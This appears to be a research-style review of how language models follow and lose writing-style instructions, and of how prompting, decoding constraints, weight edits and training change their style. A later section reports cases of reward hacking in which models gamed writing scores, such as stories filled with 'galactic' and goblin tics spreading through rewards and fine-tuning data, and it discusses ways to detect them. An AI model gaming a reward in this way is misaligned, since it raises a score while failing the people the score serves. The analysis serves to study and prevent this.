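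A tester can look for drift in tone in the same way. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave three older models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a system prompt that made them sarcastic or cold. They ran 100 conversations of 100 turns with each model in each style, and again with no style prompt. A model judge scored all 90,000 replies for features such as empathy and negative emotion. They treat a return to the default voice as a sign that the developer, rather than the user, controls how the model communicates. The user's messages were the same in every condition, so they couldn't explain a difference between the styles, but this also meant that the simulated user never reacted to a sarcastic reply as a real one might.

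*Style Amnesia* (2025), a study of models that speak, summarises drift with the adherence rate in the first turn and the average difference between that rate and the rates in later turns. Rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% over four turns give a first-turn score of 90% and an average difference of 20 points. Both numbers are necessary because a model that follows the instruction only 30% of the time in every turn has no drift.

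Scores may also fall late in a conversation because the later requests are harder to answer in the requested style. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a way to set how strongly a model follows an instruction, controls for this by comparing answers late in a conversation with answers to the same requests asked on their own. With its method, the answers within the conversation still scored lower, so harder requests couldn't explain the whole decline.

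A model sometimes stops following a style instruction because the instruction is no longer in its input. The software running a model often drops the oldest messages when a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can process. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), a small Llama model with a limit of 8,192 tokens lost its assigned style at turn 36, when the software dropped the system prompt. A tester who sees a sudden collapse like this should check whether the model's input still included the instruction.

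## Making a style instruction hold

Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that for a long time, ChatGPT kept using em dashes even when users told it to stop. On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman announced a "small-but-happy win", writing that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users tell it in their custom instructions not to use em dashes (quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters*).

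Altman gave no failure rate from before or after the change. Some users replied to him with examples of ChatGPT breaking the ban, and an apology for "ruining the em dash" that OpenAI had ChatGPT write contained an em dash. The claim covered only custom instructions, and Digital Trends warned that a ban typed into the chat might not work. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI hadn't changed the default, so people who didn't ask would still get em dashes.

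A few months later, Freeburg asked four models for essays under three conditions: no style instruction, a ban on Markdown formatting, and the same ban plus "Do not use em dashes." These are the em dash counts per 1,000 words.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
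| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even with em dashes banned, GPT-4.1 used them more often than the eight published human essays in Freeburg's sample, which averaged 3.23. When Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1's rate under the ban rose to 6.97, while Claude's stayed at zero.

Freeburg used the API instead of ChatGPT's custom instructions and didn't include GPT-5.1, the model OpenAI had just released when Altman posted, so the results don't test Altman's claim directly. They do show that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, seldom used em dashes even without a ban. Its rate of 0.15 is one or two em dashes in 10,000 words, so its zero under the explicit ban is weak evidence that it obeyed the instruction.

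### Why models break style instructions

Training can give a model a habit too strong for an instruction to remove. Freeburg's instructions cut GPT-4.1's em dash rate by two thirds but didn't eliminate em dashes. Suppose an instruction divides the odds of an em dash by ten wherever one might appear. The model would still use one 13% of the time in places where it would have used one 60% of the time, and about 0.5% of the time in places where it would have used one 5% of the time. But the strength of the habit can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly as many em dashes as DeepSeek V3 by default and used none under the instructions.

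Some of Claude's verbal habits have also survived training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes an instruction in the Claude app's system prompt for Fable 5.1 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the prompts for several versions of Claude Opus and found that such bans are added in some versions and removed in others. Breunig attributes this to Anthropic training a habit out, dropping the ban and sometimes seeing the habit return. That is plausible, but the prompts alone don't show how often each model used the words.

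A ban also has to name the thing it forbids, which may make the model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested this by measuring a word's probability with and without an instruction such as "do not say Paris". The ban made the word more likely in 27.2% of the cases where the model went on to use it, and in 12.8% of the cases where it didn't. Naming a word can therefore raise its probability, but it hadn't done so in nearly three quarters of the failures. The usual advice never to name what you don't want is too strong.

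Models can also mishandle the word "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" gave the excluded answer (here, Madrid) in 37% to 71% of cases. These were factual questions, so the rates don't carry over to style. The paper also reports that models handle negation partly by promoting a favourite alternative, such as Paris. If style bans work in a similar way, a model told not to write "delve" may overuse one substitute.

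Vague wording is another cause. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* points out that "Be concise" states a goal without identifying what to remove. The best evidence that this matters comes from Konnelly and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 5 followed defined style features much better than adjectives, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

The effect of a vague word like "concise" also depends on how the model writes by default. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default and suggests that developers revisit their "be concise" prompts (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). A prompt that used to cut 400-word answers to 250 words might cut a new model's 250-word answers to 150 and lose something the reader needs.

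Instructions can also conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes transcripts of the company's own work with its coding agent, Claude Code. Single requests contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user and the files of reusable instructions called skills disagreed. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so. The example doesn't show how often conflicts lead to the wrong style. Willison concludes from questioning Claude that Anthropic leaves parts of the app's system prompt unpublished, so users can't always find the conflicting instruction.

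Some apparent failures to hold a style are conflicts between instructions. In a test from *Drift No More?* (2025), the model must write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. The user then asks for a slightly more conversational version, then a personal anecdote, then more and more informality. A model that ends up chatty has abandoned the original style but followed the user's latest request. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which instruction was supposed to take priority.

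Finally, an instruction can lose its effect as a conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B, an older model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that the researchers suspected the cause was attention, the process by which a model gives weights to earlier tokens as it produces each new one. These weights add up to one. If the model weighted all tokens equally, a 50-token instruction would get 10% of the weight in a 500-token conversation but only 0.5% in a 10,000-token one. Real weights are far from equal, so the calculation shows only why more text could weaken an instruction.

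Training on longer conversations seems to help. The steering method in *DIAL* was trained on single answers, and its score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn of a conversation. When half of the training requests came after earlier conversation turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. But even with this longer training, the score of a variant that received its instruction only in the first turn, as a line of text, fell to 0.12.

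Users can't retrain the model, but they can repeat the instruction. This may help, since Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy recovered when a user gave a new instruction late in a conversation. Anthropic says earlier Claude models sometimes needed repetition, or gave more weight to instructions near the end of their input, but that it could delete the repeats for its newest models.

### Better wording

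Anthropic's instruction against mannered prose (needless metaphor and flourish) is about 100 words long. It defines the fault, gives two examples, and explains why readers dislike it and how to fix it. The tutorial argues that Claude can apply this to each sentence, which it can't do with "be concise". That makes sense, but neither the tutorial nor Anthropic reports how many mannered phrases appear with and without the instruction. The longer wording also takes up space in every request, and its examples show the model two of the unwanted phrases.

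Giving a reason may stop a model from obeying an instruction in an unhelpful way. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", squeezing short points into dense paragraphs. Breunig partly blames the app's old system prompt, which discouraged bullets without explaining why. That prompt also recommended writing lists inside sentences, in the form "some things include: x, y, and z", so the models may have been following it when they wrote some of those dense paragraphs.

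The Fable 5.1 prompt allows bullets where they help and explains that formatting can seem too formal in a friendly or emotional chat. The model changed at the same time as the prompt, so better answers wouldn't show that the explanation helped.

Another drawback of examples is that a model may copy them. Willison found that the Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a user requests a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, Claude offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. Copying is most likely when the request matches the example exactly, but a developer who includes one example email should still check whether every email the model writes starts to resemble it.

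A positive description states the desired style without naming the fault. Anthropic used to tell Claude Code to "default to writing no comments", with further bans on long ones. Anthropic now tells it, "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", and asks it to match how heavily that code is commented. Unlike a fixed ban, this adapts to each project, but it is harder to check because someone has to decide what counts as a match.

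An indirect instruction can affect some models much more than others. In a larger test of twelve models, Freeburg asked for "flowing prose paragraphs only" and banned Markdown, without mentioning em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of em dashes fell by 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to zero, but GPT-4.1's fell by only 14%. Because the instruction both described the desired format and banned Markdown, the test doesn't show which part reduced the em dashes.

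A writing sample can convey habits that the user couldn't describe, and Patel and colleagues found that a written profile could not replace one. But the model may also pick up the sample's subject matter or bad habits. Anthropic says that examples of tool use narrow the range of approaches its newest models take, which is a drawback when an agent has to solve a new problem but is the goal when a company wants every letter to follow its house style.

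Presets such as ChatGPT's personalities take the least effort, because the developer has already written the instruction, but they are also the least precise. A user who chooses a friendlier preset still has to ask separately for British spelling or a limit of two exclamation marks.

### Editing the answer or blocking words

A user can ask the model to revise its first draft. The one-line version of Anthropic's instruction suits this well because the model can apply it to existing sentences. Handling content before presentation can also protect accuracy, as it did when Fan had Claude Haiku solve problems before putting the answers into JSON. Revision takes extra time and tokens, and the model may change a fact while changing the style. Telling it to leave names, numbers and quotations alone helps, as does comparing these between the drafts afterwards.

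If a program can check a constraint, it can send only the failing answers back to the model for rewriting. Suppose one answer in ten contains a banned em dash, and a rewrite removes it nine times out of ten. Then 1% of answers still contain one, and the model generates about 10% more text. If failures are independent, the share of ten-answer conversations with no em dash rises from 35% to 90%.

Software can also block a word or punctuation mark while the model is writing. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a comma has 50%, an em dash 30% and a full stop 20%. The software sets the em dash to zero and rescales the others, so the comma gets 71% and the full stop 29%. If the software blocks every token that contains an em dash, no em dash can appear, however long the conversation.

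The block may cause grammatical errors, though. A model that would have written "The plan was simple — nobody had tested it" may instead join the two clauses with a comma. The block also prevents correct uses of the em dash, such as reproducing one in a quotation.

Words are harder to block than punctuation. Many take several tokens, and blocking the first also blocks other words that begin with it. The software by Paech and colleagues avoids this by waiting until the whole banned phrase appears, then going back and choosing a different token. Going back discards some text and slows generation. All these methods require control over generation, which people using an ordinary chat app don't have.

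### Changing the model's internal activations

Someone with access to a model's weights can build a style into them without ordinary training. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* describes a four-step method for doing this using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

1. Run 10,000 harmless instructions through the model twice, once with a system prompt asking for a style such as pessimism and once without it, and record the activations.
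2. At each layer of the model, subtract the plain activations from the styled ones and average the differences. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that represents the style.
3. Try the direction from each layer and have GPT-4 choose the one that produces the style best.
4. Edit the weights so that the model's layers produce more of that direction.

The edit in the last step is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

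where W is a matrix of weights that produces part of a layer's output, r is the style direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. The formula multiplies the part of the output that lies along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest alone. If α is 1.2, an output of 2 along the style direction becomes 4.4. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the edit suppresses the style.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer had the requested style and to score its quality, with GPT-4's own answer counting as a 10. They compared the edit with a system prompt and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

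| Method | Quality | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit | 7.13 | 95% |
| Weight edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

On average, the system prompt scored higher than the edit on both quality and adherence, although the researchers write that the edit matches it on quality and substantially improves adherence. The edit did better on adherence only when they mixed styles. Adding the pessimistic and poetic directions together achieved 95% adherence, compared with 75% for a system prompt for mixed styles, but quality was slightly lower, at 7.36 instead of 7.55. Adding DPO to the edit gave the best quality, but it required 10,000 preference examples per style and the training that the method is meant to avoid.

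The strength of the edit, α, needs careful tuning. The best values were between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.0 adherence fell to 45% and quality to 5.23. Oddly, this weaker edit produced worse answers than both a stronger edit and no edit, and the researchers say only that scaling matters.

An edited model doesn't need a style instruction in its input, so a long conversation can't push the instruction out. But the developer must store or apply a separate edit for each style, and the researchers found that edited models' writing was sometimes less subtle or coherent. The method also needs a system prompt that already produces the style, since the direction comes from the model's response to that prompt. For a single style in a short conversation, the prompt alone is simpler and did better in this test.

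### Anthropic's advice for three versions of Claude

The best wording can change with each model, as Anthropic's guides for three successive versions of Claude Fable show. In the Fable 5 guide, Anthropic says the model can elaborate more than a task needs, and suggests an instruction of about 90 words to begin with the outcome and leave out unneeded details. Anthropic says this works as well as listing every unwanted habit. For reports after long tasks, Anthropic adds that the model should explain each point as if it were new, because the user may be seeing the work for the first time.

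Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists different problems for that model: long, dense prose, chat answers with too little structure, and too few updates during long tasks. The mannered-prose instruction is for the dense prose. For the updates, Anthropic advises developers to look for and remove old lines such as "hold all findings for the final response" before adding a request for more updates. Developers had added these lines because some earlier models gave too many updates. Fable 5.1 gives fewer by default, so the same lines can leave users waiting minutes without an update.

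In the Fable 5.2 guide, Anthropic tells developers to control the length and tone of replies through the prompt, because the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, barely changes length. For changes partway through a conversation, it recommends putting the new instruction in the latest turn or, where the API allows it, adding another system message, because editing the original system prompt can make the API reject the next request.

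Anthropic's advice about old instructions has varied too. The company warned that skills written for models before Fable 5 were often too prescriptive and could make the output worse. It then said that Fable 5 prompts should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes. In the Fable 5.2 guide, it again tells developers to review instructions carried over from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations test code, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's prose got worse. A developer can test each old style instruction by running the same requests on the new model with and without it, and can remove it if the answers are just as good without it.

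### From "be concise" to a testable instruction

Suppose a coding agent's system prompt says, "Keep final reports concise," and the agent reports: "Auth refactor → 3/4 suites green; last one gated on staging creds." At 11 words, this is certainly concise, but a manager who hasn't followed the work may not know what to do next. The developer replaces the instruction with this one:

> The reader manages the project and hasn't seen your work. Say first whether the task is finished, then what the reader needs to do. Leave out details that wouldn't affect the reader's next step. Write at most 80 words, in complete sentences and without arrows.

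A report that follows it might read: "The new login system isn't finished. Please send the password for the test server, because the last group of tests can't run without it." This is more than twice as long as the original, but the manager can act on it.

The new instruction specifies who the reader is and what to leave out, and each part can be tested. A program can count the words and search for arrows. Someone who hasn't seen the work can read the report and say whether the task is finished and what the manager has to do. The developer can set a passing standard, then run both instructions on the same 50 tasks. For example, the standard could require that at least 48 reports pass the program's check and that readers answer both questions correctly for at least 45.

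When a manager has four decisions to make, the agent might leave one out to stay within the 80-word limit. The developer could allow longer reports in such cases, but someone would then have to read each report over the limit and judge whether it needed the extra words.

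## Changing a model's style through training

A developer can also train a model to use a style without being told to. But a habit that the developer rewards in one kind of answer may appear in others, and a score for good style can rise while the writing gets worse.

### Fine-tuning on edited examples

The simplest method is to take answers in the model's default voice, edit them into the desired style and fine-tune the model on the results. At each point in an edited answer, training raises the probability of the token the editor chose. With enough examples, the model learns to produce the style from the request alone. Many trainers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A developer can store a separate adapter for each style or user.

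*Small Is Enough* (2026) uses adapters to rewrite AI-edited text in a particular user's style. In three demonstrations, a model with 7 billion parameters was the most consistent at removing stock phrases such as "furthermore" and "in essence", but a 1.5-billion-parameter model left fewer of them than one with 3 billion. Three demonstrations are too few to rank the models. The smallest model lost some content in one of them, so a trainer should check the substance of rewritten text as well as its style.

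A model can learn anything the edited examples have in common, including things the editor didn't mean to teach. If an editor who wants plainer answers also cuts each one by a third, the model will learn to write shorter answers too. In the experiments on warmth, fine-tuning on rewritten replies made models less accurate as well as warmer.

### Training on preferred and rejected pairs

A pair of answers shows the model what to avoid as well as what to write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each pair, it tries to reduce

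loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

where P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, P₀ is the frozen copy's probability, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β is a number that the trainer sets.

Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The bracket is then log(1.5 / 0.5), or 1.10. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.640. With a smaller β, the model would have to move further from the original to reduce the loss by the same amount.

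DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood drops more. Paech and colleagues list this among DPO's known failures, along with less varied output. They designed a narrower method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), to remove overused phrases with less damage.

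FTPO trains on the single token where an unwanted phrase would begin. If a story opens "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model would continue with "Elara", training raises the scores of "Nadia", "Freya" and other plausible names above the score of "Elara". It stops adjusting these scores once the alternatives lead by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. The examples come from the researchers' phrase-blocking software, which records the rejected token and the alternatives each time it goes back to replace a banned phrase.

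They tested both methods on Google's gemma-3-12b with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 banned phrases. DPO removed 80% to 82% of the phrases, but the model's writing score fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100. FTPO removed 83% to 92%, and the score stayed within 1% of the original. Both methods used the same preference data, so the difference comes from how they trained on it. GPT-5 scored the writing with a rubric that focused on formatting, coherence, repetition and overall quality. This is good evidence that FTPO didn't damage the model's prose, but not that people would prefer it.

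### Reinforcement learning with a score for writing

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples and the developer supplies a score for each. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four stories score 11.8, 12.0, 12.1 and 12.3, for an average of 12.05. The last story scored 0.25 above average and the first 0.25 below, so training makes text like the last more likely and text like the first less likely. A small but consistent preference in the scores can therefore have a large effect over many rounds.

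The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a score for writing. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers and judges them on clarity, relevance, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. It also uses rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request. To discourage the model from exploiting the score, two rules forbid it from opening an answer with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why its answer is good.

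Moonshot keeps updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers. This should help the judge recognise correct code, but there is less reason to expect it to remove a bias towards a particular phrase. Because K2 both writes the responses and judges them, it could keep rewarding a phrase that it already overuses.

The company warns that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain. It attributes this to the preference for a single clear answer and a rule against hedges such as "I might be wrong", although neither of the two bans it has published mentions hedging. This fault might not show up in public votes, since Caoui found that arena users strongly dislike tentative answers. K2 won 85% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-v2, but that figure reflects all of its training, so we can't tell from it how much the writing score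 contributed.

A newer report combines several scores. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, describe the training of LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Each answer to a writing request gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- For the rubric score, a model judge decides whether the answer meets each requirement and takes a weighted average. Failing an essential requirement reduces the score to zero.
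- A reward model scores fluency, completeness, coherence and general quality.
- The length score is 1 if the answer is no longer than the starting model's average successful answer, and falls increasingly fast as the answer gets longer.

If the rubric score is below 0.5, the method caps the reward model's score at the rubric score. An answer that gets 0.4 on the rubric and 0.9 from the reward model therefore counts as 0.4 on both, so polish can't make up for missing what the user asked for. A similar rule limits the length score. The method also adjusts the scores to avoid double-counting when two of them measure much the same thing.

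On Arena-Hard-v2's creative prompts, LongCat-Flash scored 70.6% before this training, 82.5% after a standard version and 89.0% after the new one. But in an earlier trial on a smaller model, the creative score fell from 30.1% to 26.1% with the standard version and 21.5% with the new one. Bai and colleagues call the small trial "encouraging" and list six benchmarks on which their method beat another baseline, but creative writing isn't among them. They don't explain why the method raised the larger model's creative score but lowered the smaller one's. Arena-Hard-v2 uses a model as the judge, so neither result shows what readers would think.

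### When the score rises and the writing gets worse

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, for example, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write short stories using the LitBench reward model, which had learned from Reddit users' votes. The score kept rising over 200 training steps, but by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

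The same thing happened to a model trained to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A single "Okay" does no harm, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time has no basis for penalizing it.

To prevent this, the researchers had a second model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent outputs every five steps and look for habits in the high-scoring ones. It could add one penalty at a time. A smaller judge then checked every new output against the current penalties, and each match lowered the output's score by 0.5 points. In the example of four stories, suppose there is a penalty for "galactic" and only the story that scored 12.3 contains the word. Its score drops to 11.8, below the group's new average of 11.925, so training now discourages the story it would have encouraged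 most.

If all four stories contained "galactic", each would lose 0.5 points and the average would fall by the same amount, so the penalty would have no effect. A penalty works only while some of the answers still lack the habit.

| Training for stories | Reward model's score, late in training | Best score on outside benchmark | Final score on outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
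| With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model with the higher reward score did worse on the outside benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing. That benchmark also relies on a model judge, so the 3.2-point gap between the best scores is weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement. The collapse into "galactic" stories is obvious without a model judge. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this didn't prevent reward hacking.

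A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily produce a better writer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained small Qwen models to write stories, using other Qwen models as judges. A judge that was right on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better writer than a later version of the same judge that was right on 82.3%. The test pairs were stories by people, but during the writer's training the judge judged stories by a model whose writing kept changing. In another run, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point in training opened with the same line.

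"Right" and "better" here mean agreement with a larger Qwen model, which matched Reddit votes on 79% of pairs. No people read the new stories, but their shared opening line shows that highly rated stories can be extremely repetitive. Standard reward models may be even less reliable, since Ying and colleagues found that they did little better than guessing on pairs of competent texts.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

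The best-documented case in a released product comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT‑5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often a typical user saw either word.

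The increase was larger with GPT‑5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. ChatGPT then had a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per Nerdy response as per other response. But a third of the mentions still came from responses without the Nerdy prompt.

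OpenAI next examined its training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring those words in 16. If the 21 datasets were independent and the reward had no preference, it would favour those words in 16 or more datasets about 1% of the time.

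The comparison doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in the same answers and scoring them again, but its account doesn't describe such a test. Training would make mentions of goblins more common under either explanation.

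The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit had spread, OpenAI tracked how often answers with and without that prompt mentioned the creatures during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions under the Nerdy prompt had gone from 2% to 8% of answers, mentions without it might have gone from 0.05% to 0.2%.

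This is good evidence of transfer, though something else in the training could have raised both rates. A stronger test would be to train a second copy without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still increased. Researchers can also create such a habit on purpose. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned habits carry over to other contexts, had a small Qwen model answer 10,000 requests under a prompt that combined part of the Nerdy prompt with an instruction to mention goblins. One answer, to a question about the time in Perth, cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". Researchers can fine-tune a model on such answers in one context and count the mentions of goblins in others.

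OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. Reinforcement learning then led the model to mention goblins more often, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples could learn the habit without the original reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were relevant.

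OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT‑5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. This removed the prompt that produced most of the mentions but did not change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. These changes address the cause, but OpenAI gives no measurements from a model trained after them. A filter on words alone would also remove legitimate examples, such as a biology answer about pigeons.

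GPT‑5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT‑5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, so retiring the preset couldn't have solved the problem by itself. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This stopgap had to be in the prompt for every Codex session, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove it.

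### Retraining a small model to drop its tells

A much smaller project shows how a trainer can accidentally exploit a style score. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes retraining a 4-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Air. Kannike wrote a program that counts em dashes, "not X, but Y" constructions, lists of three, words such as "delve" and other signs of AI writing, then weights the counts to produce a "slop score" per 1,000 words. Human writing usually scores below 15, while the original model averaged 121.

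Kannike used distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The first teacher was the same Qwen model with a plain-style prompt and software that suppressed its usual voice as it wrote. This teacher answered 288 training prompts, and Kannike fine-tuned an adapter on the answers that passed basic checks. The student scored about 20 without a style prompt or the software.

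For the second round, Kannike made a new teacher by giving the first student a plain-style prompt and changing four neurons to suppress "not X, but Y". The new student, trained on the teacher's 171 best answers, had a slop score of 9.9 on 40 prompts that hadn't been used in training. That was a good score, but the student wrote badly. An opinion piece about a company's new customer database took no position. A blog post about moving to a new city turned into a story about a family with a leaking apartment. An article on houseplants cited a university study that the model had made up.

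The student had also begun joining sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original. Kannike traced this to the teacher's prompt, which included an instruction to join sentences with "because, so, but, which". Two rounds of imitation had amplified the pattern, as reusing outputs seems to have amplified OpenAI's goblins. The pattern didn't affect the slop score because the program didn't count it.

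Kannike then added a second filter that checked whether an answer did what the prompt asked. An opinion piece had to state a position early, a personal reflection had to be in the first person, an email needed a greeting, and the length had to be roughly right. The filter also counted the new sentence joins, as well as made-up studies and percentages. For the third round, the teacher wrote three answers to each prompt. Kannike kept only those that scored below 12, showed no signs of damage and passed every task check. About 30% passed, which left 161 answers for training.

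| Model | Slop score | Answers in the human range | Answers that did what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 121 | not given | 78% |
| Second round | 9.9 | 80% | 60% |
| Third round (released) | 12.5 | 68% | 80% |

The slop score's slight rise of 2.6 between rounds could be mostly noise, since Kannike reports that the released model scored 10.2 in one run and 12.5 in another because of sampling differences. The improvement in doing what was asked is more convincing, though still uncertain. If that check used the same 40 prompts, acceptable answers rose from 24 to 32. The slop score's fall from 121 is far too large to be noise, and em dashes went from 20.5 per 1,000 words to none.

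Kannike also gave the released model a 30-question factual quiz, and it got every answer right. This rules out a severe loss of knowledge, but a model that got 5% of such questions wrong would still have about a one-in-five chance of a perfect score. The quiz also can't detect made-up details in longer writing. The model still invents people and places, such as a coffee shop on Maple Street run by a woman named Maria. Kannike says this is because every round rewarded concrete detail.

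Kannike describes other limits. The released model's prose is flat, with runs of short statements, and it often writes about 200 words when asked for 150. The tests cover only short English prose in four genres. One person designed the score, wrote the filters and read the samples, and no outside readers had compared the models blind. The project shows that a few hundred prompts and a laptop are enough to remove a list of tells, but it doesn't show that readers prefer the result.

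### Testing a retrained model

Prompts held out from training show whether a style carries over to new requests, but a small set will usually miss a rare habit. If "goblin" appears in one answer in 1,000, Kannike's 40 prompts would have only a 4% chance of catching it. A tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and roughly 9,600 from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a 175% increase from that rate. A large developer can easily generate that many answers and search them with a program.

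The tester should also sample answers from outside the condition that the trainer rewarded. If the training targeted a playful preset, the tester can compare answers from before and after training with that preset, with other presets and with no preset. An average across all responses could hide a problem in a preset that few people use. Code, other languages and long conversations need separate samples, because a habit may appear there even if the training used only short English essays.

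To find new habits such as "galactic", the tester can compare the two models' vocabularies, opening lines and ways of joining sentences. A person or another model should also read the outputs, since a program can only count patterns that someone has defined. Baldo and colleagues accepted a proposed penalty only if the habit appeared in answers to at least two different prompts, which helps distinguish a habit of the model from a word that suits one request.

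Finally, people who didn't design the reward should compare the old and new models without knowing which is which. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a score for writing quality with checks on whether the model had obeyed constraints. Expert readers preferred the resulting model in 72.75% of pairwise comparisons, and its score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 83.4% to 86.7%. A second model judge is a weaker substitute for human readers. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen model recheck one of their main comparisons, the method they had rated better won only 42 of 80 pairs, which could easily be chance.

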